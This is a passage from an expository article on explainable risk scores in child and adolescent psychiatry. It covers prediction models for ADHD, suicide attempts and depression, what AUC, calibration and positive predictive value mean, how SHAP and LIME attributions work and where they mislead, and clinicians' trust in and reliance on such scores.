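# Explainable risk scores in child and adolescent psychiatry: trust, over-reliance and the case for transparency

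## Risk scores in child psychiatry and what it means to trust one

Child and adolescent psychiatry diagnoses and treats mental disorders in people under about 18. In this field, a risk score is a number, usually a probability, that a statistical model gives for a future outcome in one child, such as an ADHD diagnosis before the age of nine or a first suicide attempt in the early teens. The model calculates the score from facts about the child, such as past diagnoses, questionnaire answers or a recorded interview. It is trained on the histories of many other children to relate such facts to the outcome. Software that shows the score to a clinician, who then makes the decision, is a form of decision support. Many of these tools add an explanation of why the model gave the child that score. One common kind, feature attribution, shows how much each input raised or lowered the score.

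Prediction is appealing in child psychiatry because mental illness often starts young. Cortese, Arango and colleagues (2026), in *Child and adolescent psychiatry*, put the peak age of onset across all mental disorders at 14.5 years, with about a third of cases beginning before 14 and about half before 18. Clinicians often recognise these disorders late. Zhou and Geng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, point out that a young person may come to the clinic with bad sleep, irritability or a refusal to go to school well before meeting the criteria for any diagnosis. A model that identified children who would later become ill, some years ahead, would give families and services more time to act. Whether to trust such a model depends first on what its accuracy figures mean, and these are easy to misread.

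### Predicting ADHD from health records

In April 2026 a group at Duke University published a model that uses a child's ordinary medical records to estimate whether and when a doctor will diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Early attention deficit hyperactivity disorder prediction from longitudinal electronic health records*, Hill, Loh and colleagues (2026) first trained a general model on the electronic records of more than 720,000 patients to learn how medical histories tend to unfold. They then tuned it on those of more than 140,000 children to predict an ADHD diagnosis between birth and the age of nine. For four-year predictions made by the age of five, they report an AUC of 0.92.

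The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child who goes on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. The Duke model ranks the two children correctly in about 92 of every 100 such pairs.

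That is a high figure, though AUCs depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. *TEDDY* (2026), which describes a model trained on children's diagnosis codes, reports 0.847 for ADHD, with each affected child scored just before the visit at which a doctor first recorded the diagnosis. *Early identification of children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* reports 0.711 from administrative health data alone. The children, time horizons and comparison groups all differ, so nobody should use the three numbers to rank the models.

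Hill and colleagues found that the model performed consistently across sex, race, ethnicity and type of insurance. Their summary reports no test on records from another health system, which is a more demanding check because a model can learn the habits of the doctors who wrote its training data. Zhou and Geng describe a related problem, outcome leakage, in which a model built on health records seems to predict a diagnosis but is actually detecting signs that clinicians already suspect one, such as a referral or a prescription. The Duke group also found that ADHD was strongly associated with earlier developmental, behavioural and psychiatric conditions. Part of the 0.92 could therefore reflect children whose doctors already suspected ADHD. A flag might still shorten such a child's wait, but it would add less than one would expect from that figure for a child whom no specialist has seen.

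Duke Health, the university's hospital system, says in *AI Tool May Spot ADHD Years Before Children Are Diagnosed* that the tool does not diagnose ADHD and that clinics should wait for further studies before using it. The clinical reference service epocrates adds that the study did not show that using the tool improves diagnosis, access to care or outcomes for children.

### From ranking to false alarms

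A clinic can't tell from a good ranking alone how many of the children it calls in will turn out to need help. It has to pick a threshold, flag every child above it, and count how many of them needed help. The threshold's sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome who are flagged, and its specificity is the share of children without the outcome who are not flagged.

Take 10,000 adolescents, 1% of whom will have the outcome, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

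| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, here 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. More than nine in ten of the alarms are false, even though the model catches most of the children it should catch and wrongly flags only one in ten of the rest. The trouble is that "the rest" is a very large group. In general:

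positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of all the children who will have the outcome. Raise it from 1% to 10% and leave the model alone, and the same threshold yields 800 true alarms and 900 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. A positive predictive value therefore belongs to a population as much as to a model. A figure earned in a specialist clinic, where many of the children are ill, will drop when a school adopts the same tool.

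Zhou and Geng write that a false alarm may stigmatise an adolescent, frighten the family, bring closer surveillance, and use up appointments that somebody else needed. Among the 20 missed adolescents in the table, a reassuring score may delay the assessment of someone whose risk is climbing. Zhou and Geng add that a school tool that marks a quarter of the pupils as high risk may be unusable if nobody has the capacity to see them.

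A risk score can also mislead if it is poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if its stated risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 children given a score of 20% have the outcome. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If a calibrated model never gives a risk above 40%, doubling every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the children stay in the same order, but a true 10% now reads as 20%. Conversely, a model that gave each of the 10,000 adolescents above a score of 1% would match the observed frequency but have an AUC of 0.5. A clinician needs calibration to tell a mother how worried to be, but discrimination is mostly enough for deciding whom to see first on a waiting list.

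### Predicting a first suicide attempt

The base rate limits risk scores most when they predict suicidal behaviour. A model from Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, shows both what careful work can achieve and its limits. In *Machine Learning Prediction of First Suicide Attempts in Early Adolescence*, Nguyen, Dwyer and colleagues (2026) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which enrolled 11,864 American children aged nine or ten at 21 sites. They studied the 660 children who had suicidal thoughts at the start but had never made an attempt. Within four years, 83 of them, about one in eight, had made a first attempt.

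The team began with 187 predictors, covering social circumstances, symptoms, cognitive tests and brain scans, and dropped the brain scans because they did not improve the predictions. The most important predictors included female sex, self-harm, access to means, anxiety, impulsivity, the severity of suicidal thoughts and parental income. Orygen stresses in its announcement, *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), that most of the key predictors can be measured in routine care.

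Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on children from 14 sites and tested it on children from the other seven. The test was external in that no children from those seven sites were in the training data. However, all 21 sites belong to one research study with a common design, and an ordinary clinic would be a harder test. At the seven test sites, the AUC was 0.75, the sensitivity 65%, the specificity 69% and the positive predictive value 23%.

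Among 1,000 such children, about 126 will attempt suicide. The model flags roughly 350 children, including about 80 of the 126, and misses the other 45 or so. Based on suicidal thoughts alone, a clinician would estimate the risk at 13%. A flag raises that estimate to 23%, and the absence of a flag roughly halves it. This is useful information about children whom everyone already had reason to worry about, but much of the 23% comes from that group's high base rate. Among adolescents at large, with a base rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 2%.

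The paper also reports an expected calibration error of 0.03. Researchers calculate this by sorting children into bands by predicted risk, taking the gap in each band between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to bands with more children. An error of three percentage points is good, but it rests on small numbers. The seven test sites had about 200 children and, if attempts were as common there as elsewhere, about 25 attempts. The reported intervals are wide, from 15% to 34% for the positive predictive value and from 50% to 80% for the specificity.

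Models have a worse record of predicting death by suicide, which is much rarer than an attempt. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models from 86 papers, covering about 20 million people from general and patient populations, not specifically children. The pooled AUC was 0.79, a little above Orygen's. In the 36 cohort studies that allowed the calculation, the positive predictive value was 2.8%. Researchers had fitted these exploratory models to the same data on which they measured performance, so the figures, if anything, overstate how well the models predict. Machine learning models did somewhat better than the rest, but the difference could have been chance, and Corke and colleagues conclude that the superiority of machine learning is unproven.

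Based on evidence of this kind, the 2022 self-harm guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), NG225, advises against using risk assessment tools to predict future suicide or self-harm. Mizrahi (2025) reports this advice in *Self-harm and Suicide Risk in Young People*, written for the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, and cites two findings in support. Commonly used tools had a pooled positive predictive value of 6%, and in a British cohort, most of the patients who died by suicide within six months of harming themselves had been labelled "low risk". She does not present either finding as specific to young people. She recommends replacing scores with a personal assessment of the young person's distress and circumstances, followed by quick follow-up and a safety plan that clinician and patient write together.

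As Mizrahi words it, the advice seems to cover a model like Orygen's, because the objection is to using a tool for prediction, however it calculates risk. The case against the older scales was empirical, so one could argue that it is weaker against a model that achieves 23% rather than 6%, but the two percentages concern different outcomes in different people. False reassurance also remains a concern, because Orygen's model did not flag about a third of the children who went on to attempt suicide.

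### Predicting depression and anxiety from speech

A model published in July 2026 uses interviews with children instead of records or checklists. Psychologists at Stanford University had recorded 204 children aged 9 to 13 talking about stressful events in their lives. None of the children had a mental disorder at the time, according to *A child’s language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026), an account by NIH, the American agency that funded the work. When the researchers saw them again four or six years later, 20.1% had a mood or anxiety disorder.

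Antonacci and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence*, analyzed the transcripts in four ways. One method counts words in psychological categories, one weighs individual words, one finds topics, and one uses the language model RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning. The children's sentence structure, including their use of small words such as "and" or "to", predicted later psychopathology better than what they described.

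Stanford's *Kids’ speech can signal risk of future mental health problems* (2026) calls the models "very accurate" and says that all four outperformed human experts. The figures in the paper itself, by Antonacci and colleagues, are much more modest and concern two separate outcomes. One is the score on a later questionnaire about symptoms such as low mood and worry. For this outcome, the researchers used cross-validation, splitting the children into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, in rotation. The best language model explained 16.2% of the variation in the scores of children it had not been trained on (interval 4.7% to 25.8%). A simpler model that used only demographic facts and experts' ratings of how severe each child's stress had been explained 7.0% (−4.1% to 16.1%), so the two intervals overlap. The analysis of individual words explained only 7.6%.

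The other outcome is a diagnosis, which is the one a parent would ask about. The simple model reached an AUC of 0.704. Adding language raised the AUC to between 0.709 and 0.735, depending on the method, and changed the positive predictive value from 36% to between 34% and 38%. In their reply to the journal's referees, the researchers describe the gains as modest. They also say that they had not cross-validated or externally validated these diagnostic models, which they built to test whether language carries extra information, not for use in clinics. The human experts rated the severity of past stress, which is a different task from forecasting a diagnosis, so it is a little unfair to say that they did worse than the models at forecasting.

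In material accompanying the paper, the researchers ranked individual sentences by predicted risk to show what the RoBERTa analysis had picked up. According to Stanford's account, mentions of therapists and counsellors were among the strongest protective signals. But the low-risk end of the published list includes "Therapist, psychologist, psychiatrist?" and "Antidepressants, stimulants, lithium?", which read like an interviewer's questions, and the interview script does contain a question about seeing such professionals. The high-risk end includes "Okay, and what happened?" If interviewers asked more follow-up questions of children who had more to tell, some of the signal may come from the interviewers' words.

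None of the three models has reached routine care. Duke Health asks for more studies, Stanford's senior author Ian Gotlib names a larger dataset as the next step, and Orygen describes what its model could enable. Clinics now mostly use older, simpler tools, such as the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a questionnaire that Mizrahi lists among the commonly used risk tools. For ADHD, they also have the QbTest, which combines a performance task with motion tracking. Cortese and colleagues call it the only test for the condition cleared by both the FDA and NICE. They say it may support a clinician's diagnosis but not replace it, and that exactly how it should support one is unclear. The QbTest measures a child's current performance, so it is a form of decision support but not a risk score.

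### What is different about children

The outcome that a risk score predicts is less settled in children than in adults. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, clinicians who assessed the same child agreed fairly well on some diagnoses and poorly on others. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Cortese and colleagues cite values of 0.69 for autism and 0.61 for ADHD but only 0.28 for major depression, though they caution that the loose design of the trials may have lowered the figures. A model trained on depression diagnoses in medical records therefore learns from labels that a second clinician might well not have given, and some of its false alarms will be children whom another doctor would have diagnosed.

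Children's diagnoses also emerge and change as they age. Cortese and colleagues estimate that 6.8% of children aged five to nine and 12.4% of those aged ten to fourteen have a mental disorder. By the formula above, one threshold will produce different positive predictive values in the two groups even if the model works equally well in both. Children also show distress differently at different ages, so testing a model on sixteen-year-olds gives little evidence of how it will perform on ten-year-olds. The end of a study is also an arbitrary cutoff. About half of all mental disorders begin after 18, so a child counted as a false alarm at fifteen may have the diagnosis at twenty.

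Much of the information comes from adults around the child. In *Early identification of children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, adding the Early Development Instrument, a questionnaire that teachers complete about young children, improved the predictions. This can be a strength, because a teacher sees the child for hours every day, but it also means that a score partly measures how closely adults have observed the child. Zhou and Geng warn that health records reflect access to care, schools' referral habits and families' readiness to seek help, and that adolescents from minority-language families or with little access to care may go unrecognised. Such a child may get a low score only because nobody has recorded their difficulties.

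In the Stanford study, a parent gave written consent and the child gave written assent, and participants consented for themselves once they turned 18, which is ordinary practice in research with minors. In a clinic, this arrangement would mean that the person who accepts the score is usually not the person it describes, which raises a moral question about what each of them is owed. Zhou and Geng add that an adolescent's need for privacy can conflict with a parent's responsibility and with a clinician's duty to protect.

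Finally, the result may stay with the child for a long time. A five-year-old flagged for ADHD had no say in it and has more than a decade of school ahead, during which teachers and doctors may read the file. One of the Stanford paper's referees asked the researchers to discuss stigma and labelling. In response, they wrote that their predictions "are not diagnostic or deterministic" and that any clinical use would need safeguards against unintended labelling. A busy reader of a medical file may not keep that distinction in mind.

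### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in a risk score is different from the score's trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the result is uncertain, an attitude researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a system deserve trust, such as tested accuracy in children like the one being assessed. Suppose a hospital buys an ADHD model with a clear and pleasant display, and its paediatricians like it and report high trust. Many of their patients, however, are children of recent migrants with short medical records. Nobody has checked how the model performs on such records, so nobody knows yet whether it deserves the paediatricians' trust.

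Reliance describes whether a person follows a score, adjusts to it or sets it aside. It often tracks trust, but not always. A psychiatrist on a night shift may distrust a suicide score and still admit every adolescent it flags, because the hospital requires a written justification for sending one of them home. She would report low trust on a questionnaire, even though the admission figures would show near-complete reliance. A study that measures only trust or only reliance can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

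Over-reliance means following a score when it is wrong, and under-reliance means dismissing it when it is right. For example, a thirteen-year-old gets a low suicide risk score and then mentions that she has been saving up tablets. The model's inputs don't include this fact, but the clinician still sends her home because of the score. In a case of under-reliance, a model flags a seven-year-old for ADHD, but the doctor dismisses the flag because the boy sits quietly through a twenty-minute appointment, and he isn't diagnosed until three years later.

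Both definitions need care when the score is a probability. If a model gives a child a 20% risk and the child stays well, that does not make the score wrong, since four out of five such children should stay well. The score is wrong if it is far from the actual frequency among similar children, which nobody can judge from a single case. Counting instances of over-reliance therefore requires cases where the right answer is already known or errors have been planted on purpose.

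The word "calibrated" also has two uses here. A calibrated score is one whose stated risks match observed frequencies. Calibrated trust is a person's trust that rises and falls with the score's reliability. Either can exist without the other. For example, a clinic's depression score might be accurate for patients over fourteen but state about twice the true risk for those under ten. A psychiatrist who relies on it for the teenagers and discounts it for the young children has calibrated trust, even though the score is poorly calibrated for the youngest patients. A colleague at another clinic has miscalibrated trust if he ignores a score that is well calibrated at every age because one false alarm badly upset a family. The first psychiatrist knows when to discount the score because her hospital tested the model and broke down the results by age. She could not have learned this from the information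 displayed with an individual child's score.

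## How a score is explained and what the explanation leaves out

A clinician who sees only a score of 20% has little to check it against. Many tools add an explanation, which usually comes from a second calculation run after the model has produced the score. These explanations differ in what they measure, and readers often misunderstand what a particular one measures.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

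An invented model, used here as an example, estimates an adolescent's risk of a depressive episode in the coming year from four inputs. Like many risk models, it works in log-odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% risk, −1.4 means about 20% and −3.0 about 5%. A model can add any number of contributions on this scale without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%.

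A 14-year-old girl has harmed herself in the past, sleeps badly and has missed 14 days of school this term. Her parents support her well.

| Input | This girl | Average adolescent | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-harm (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.10 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Poor sleep (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.25 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| School days missed | 14 | 4 | +0.04 | +0.4 |
| Parental support (0 to 10) | 8 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

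The baseline is the model's average output, −3.0. Each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the girl's value and the average, so the missed days give 0.04 × (14 − 4) = +0.4. The sum is

−3.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = −1.4

or a risk of about 20%. A feature attribution display would typically draw the contributions as four bars, and the clinician could see at a glance that self-harm and sleep account for most of the gap between this girl and the average. The bars are harder to convert into percentages. Added to the baseline, +0.4 raises the risk from 5% to 7%, but as the last step in this girl's sum it takes her from 14% to 20%.

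Anyone can read the contributions off a model with fixed weights, but many newer models have none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method for any model, called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the score and the baseline. Starting from the baseline, the software reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how far each one moves the output. The order can matter, so the method averages over every possible order. For input i among M inputs, the contribution is

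φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in v when i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up each input's contribution, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up exactly to the score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input whose effect grows when someone revises the model never gets less credit than before.

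The averaging hides interactions. A second model might give poor sleep more weight in adolescents who have harmed themselves. In that model, revealing self-harm first adds 0.6 and sleep then adds 0.9, while revealing sleep first adds 0.3 and self-harm then adds 1.2. The averages are +0.9 for self-harm and +0.6 for sleep, the same as in the table. This girl's bars would be identical under both models, although sleep affects the score differently in each.

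An exact calculation also needs an output for every possible set of inputs, and each new input doubles the number of sets. The Orygen team began with 187 predictors, for which the number of sets has 57 digits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a shortcut that gives exact values for models built from decision trees. For many other models, the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

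An older method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many altered copies of the child's record, gets the model's score for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The copies most like the original count most in the fit, and the weights in the sum are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept that some models behave too irregularly, even close to one record, for any such sum to describe them well. LIME also alters the copies at random, so a second run may give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

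### Whether ending the absence would lower the risk

A parent who sees +0.4 beside school absence may well conclude that getting the girl back to school would lower her risk. Removing that 0.4 leaves log-odds of −1.8, or a risk of 14%, but this is the score she would get with the average four days of absence. Entering zero missed days instead of her 14 lowers the log-odds by 0.04 × 14 = 0.56, to a risk of about 12%. This calculation correctly describes the model, but it does not show what would happen to the girl if she went back to school.

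The model's weight for absence comes from adolescents who happened to attend or miss school, not from an experiment that changed their attendance. The girl's bar for absence is therefore +0.4 in each of three possible cases. Classmates may be bullying her, which keeps her at home and puts her at risk, so sending her back could leave the risk where it was or raise it. She may already be becoming depressed and unable to get out of bed, in which case the absence is a symptom. Or the absence may itself do harm by cutting her off from her friends, and going back would help.

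Sarpong and Commey list such causal readings among the errors in published research. To justify a causal reading, researchers need a separate causal model, with assumptions about what influences what.

Tang, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues (2024) mistake a SHAP ranking for evidence of cause in *Analysis and evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence on suicide risk assessment*. They used 1,000 records collected at a Sri Lankan hospital, half of them from people who had died by suicide. The people were 10 to 98 years old, with a mean age of about 52, so the results are weak evidence about children. SHAP ranked anger problems as the most important input, and the researchers conclude that these were "the primary cause of death by suicide" in their data. The ranking doesn't show this, because anger might contribute to suicide or might accompany an illness that does.

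The researchers also seem to have misread their table of contributions for one 56-year-old. They describe being a Christian as the most important preventing factor, but race has the largest negative value, −0.157, and religion only −0.030.

### The comparison group

The size and even the direction of the absence bar depend on whom the software compares the girl with. Suppose a clinic compares her with its own patients instead of adolescents in general. Half of these patients have harmed themselves, three-quarters sleep badly, and on average they have missed 19 days of school and have a parental support score of 3.

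| | Compared with all adolescents | Compared with clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 (5%) | −1.4 (20%) |
| Earlier self-harm | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Poor sleep | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| School days missed | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Parental support | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Score | −1.4 (20%) | −1.4 (20%) |

The girl, the model and the score are the same, but her school absence now counts as lowering the score because she has missed less school than the typical patient. Both columns are correct. The left one compares her with adolescents in general, and the right one compares her with other patients. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect in neural networks, where an input that matters against one baseline can become irrelevant against another.

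Sarpong and Commey argue that this is a fault only if researchers fail to state the baseline or present one set of contributions as the only correct one. That seems right, but the clinician still has to know the comparison group and keep it in mind. In Tang and colleagues' data, where half the people had died by suicide, the usual baseline would be a risk of about 50%. Someone whose bars nearly all pointed downwards could still have a score far above an ordinary patient's risk.

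### Other ways to explain the same score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the score. If the clinic follows up everyone above 15%, the girl's display might show that with five missed days instead of 14, her score would have been just under the threshold. It could also show that with good sleep the score would have been 10%, or that without the earlier self-harm it would have been 8%. All three are true of the model, and the display's designer chooses which to show. The designer can leave out changes that nobody can make, such as undoing past self-harm. The remaining changes then look even more like advice, but they are no more evidence of cause and effect than the bars are.

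Counterfactuals can show some of the information that an attribution loses by averaging. In the model where sleep and self-harm interact, good sleep would lower this girl's score to about 7% instead of 10%, although the attribution bars are the same. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) combines the two approaches, using Shapley values to find the inputs that count for or against a classification.

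A rule explanation gives a few conditions that are enough to determine the result. For this girl, the rule could be that any adolescent with earlier self-harm and poor sleep scores above 10%, whatever their attendance and parental support. Methods such as Anchors search for such rules by altering the record and checking whether the result stays the same. A rule is easy to remember, but this one doesn't show that her score is twice the 10% threshold, and it gives no information about an adolescent who meets only one of the conditions.

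An interpretable model needs no second calculation to explain its score, because the calculation is itself the explanation. A clinic could replace the invented model with a points table that gives 3 points for earlier self-harm, 2 for poor sleep, 1 for more than ten missed days and −1 for strong parental support. If zero points means log-odds of −3.0 and each point adds 0.3, the girl's 5 points give log-odds of −1.5, or a risk of 18%. The clinician can redo the sum on paper. Short decision trees have the same advantage, and some researchers want only interpretable models used for serious decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a simple form is not enough, since nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs. A readable table also doesn't show that its points are right for every group of children, or that changing an input would change the outcome.

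A range around the score can show its uncertainty. If a score of 20% is based on 50 similar adolescents, ten of whom had an episode, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If it is based on 5,000, of whom 1,000 had an episode, the interval narrows to 19% to 21%. Unlike the bars, the range shows how much evidence supports the score, though clinicians may or may not find it useful. It accounts only for chance variation in the data. If all 5,000 adolescents lived in another country with a different school system, the narrow interval would be falsely reassuring.

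### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's calculation and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. A clinician can judge whether it is plausible by reading the explanation, but finding out whether it is faithful requires testing.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that an explanation produced after the fact can ever be fully faithful. They argue that if it reproduced everything a complex model computes, it would be the model, and there would have been nothing to explain. The argument shows that such an explanation must leave something out, but what it includes can still be accurate, just as the bar for poor sleep is a correct average of two different effects.

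Sarpong and Commey describe several tests of whether an explanation reflects how the model works. In one, researchers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the score changes sharply. Removing inputs can create records unlike any in the training data, however, so a sharp change may only show that the record is unusual. Retraining the model without those inputs avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. Another test scrambles the model's internal weights. If the explanation hardly changes afterwards, it cannot have been describing the model, and two well-known methods for images failed in this way. Different tests can also rank the same methods differently, so passing one test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable.

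When inputs overlap, it is unclear what a faithful attribution should look like. Suppose the girl's record contains two counts of missed days, one from the school and one from the local authority. They always match, and the model uses only the school's count. If the software varies each count separately, the school's gets +0.4 and the authority's gets 0, which reflects how the model works. If the software keeps the counts matched, knowing either is as good as knowing both, so each gets +0.2. Both results are Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions can differ by any factor, so a report that does not specify which it used is incomplete.

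Different methods can produce different explanations for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs, none of it clinical. For a neural network that classified defendants from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for a number of defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. Agreement was sometimes good, as on the photographs, where LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90.

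Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey reply that methods which measure different things ought to disagree. They would check that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and handle missing inputs the same way before concluding that one is unreliable. This answers much of the theoretical worry. In a clinic, however, the software's supplier will usually have made these choices, and a clinician who sees one set of bars won't know that another method would have ranked school absence first. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published studies, which includes the comparison group, the test of faithfulness and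 the method's known weaknesses. A hospital could ask a supplier for the same information.

### A wrong entry and a wrong model

How much an explanation helps depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the girl never harmed herself. She once cut her hand on a kitchen knife, and a hurried doctor in the emergency department coded the injury as self-harm. The display lists self-harm first, at +0.9, so the clinician asks about it, and the girl's mother explains that the cut was an accident. Correcting the entry lowers the score from 20% to 8%. Without the explanation, the clinician would have had little reason to check that one entry in a long record.

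Explanations can also reveal errors that affect a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the output of a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers also cite a medical example in which the patient's identification number strongly predicted the outcome. This kind of error is hard to notice from the predictions alone but would stand out in a list of reasons.

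A missing entry is much harder to spot. If another girl has harmed herself but nobody recorded it, the software enters 0, and the contribution is 1.0 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.1. A display limited to the main reasons would leave out a bar that short. Her score is 8% when it should be 20%, and nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to ask about self-harm.

Now suppose that every entry is correct but the model overstates the risk for adolescents in foster care. They miss school for court hearings and changes of placement, and in this invented case such absences have little to do with depression. Of 200 adolescents in foster care with scores of about 20%, about 40 should have a depressive episode, but only 20 do. A boy in foster care whose record matches the girl's gets the same four bars and the same 20%, although only 10% of adolescents like him have an episode. His entries are accurate and his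 bars add up, but the explanation reproduces the model's error because it faithfully shows how the model calculated his score.

A clinician who knows why the boy missed school might sensibly discount the absence bar. That would lower her estimate to 14%, still well above 10%, and she couldn't tell how much further to lower it. To find the fault, someone has to compare scores with outcomes for many adolescents in foster care.

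Adding foster care to the model's inputs would not reveal the fault either. A reader can see from Tang and colleagues' table that race lowered one person's score, but not whether a reduction of that size is justified.

A supplier could also hide a fault on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on real records while its LIME and SHAP explanations showed no sign of it. Both methods test the model on artificial records, and the researchers had built the model not to discriminate on such records. An explanation that shows no discrimination is therefore poor evidence that a model treats groups fairly.

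### CHiRPE and what clinicians prefer to read

Most researchers working on these methods don't question how explanations are displayed. A team at Orygen and several universities instead worked with clinicians to design the explanations for CHiRPE (Clinical High-Risk Prediction with Explainability), a tool that assesses psychosis risk from a recorded interview. They used 944 transcripts from 24 clinics in several countries (Fong, Wang and colleagues, *CHiRPE*, 2026). The 581 people interviewed were 12 to 30 years old, with a mean age of about 21, so many were adults.

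The interview covers 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. The software matches the interviewer's questions to the standard wording and cuts the transcript into parts, one for each kind of symptom. A language model rewrites each part as a short third-person summary. A classifier labels each summary high-risk or healthy, and the majority label becomes the result. SHAP then shows which words in the summaries pushed the classifier towards "high-risk".

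All three versions of the classifier had an accuracy over 90% and an AUC between 0.95 and 0.97. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 83.6% of the transcripts were labelled high-risk, and a program that gave every transcript that label would be right just as often. The AUC doesn't have this weakness, but it measures how well the classifier separated high-risk people from healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart than two patients with different problems. The label also records whether trained research assistants judged the person to be at high risk at the time. Nobody tested whether CHiRPE could predict who later developed psychosis, so strictly it gives a classification and not a risk score.

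Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven formats for how interpretable they were, from 1 to 5.

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar plot of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript or summary with words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One narrative paragraph | 4.08 |
| Narratives for several symptom areas | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
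| Symptom plot with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred text to single words. They rated the combination of graph and text highest, but the four highest-rated formats did not differ significantly. Ratings of how well each format fitted clinical reasoning showed much the same pattern, though only five people gave them. In the written comments, some experts asked for shorter text, and one couldn't tell whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The questionnaire described the tool as "very exciting" and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisers. This may have raised the ratings overall, but it is a weaker explanation for the large differences between formats.

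The narratives that the experts liked only loosely reflect the classifier's calculation. SHAP identifies the most influential symptom areas, and another language model then writes a paragraph about each area and picks a quotation from the interview. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in these narratives were contradicted. Even an accurate paragraph about a young man's feelings of guilt describes what he told the interviewer, and a clinician could easily mistake it for an account of how the classifier reached its result. The bar plot of single words reflects the calculation much more closely, but it received the lowest rating.

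The experts rated how well they understood each format, but the questionnaire did not test whether any format helped them notice a wrong classification. Fong and colleagues, who presented CHiRPE at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, say their next step is real-world testing at the 24 sites.

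## Whether safe use needs reasons or tested accuracy

A psychiatrist who sees a score of 20% for the 14-year-old girl, with four bars to explain it, still has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers disagree about what would make it safe to do so. Some want a reason for every score, so that the clinician can check it and decide what to do next. Others want models so simple to read in full that they need no separate explanation. A third group would accept a score that nobody can explain if the model behind it has done well in careful tests. Most of these researchers write about medicine in general, so their arguments need some checking before anyone applies them to children.

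### A reason for every score

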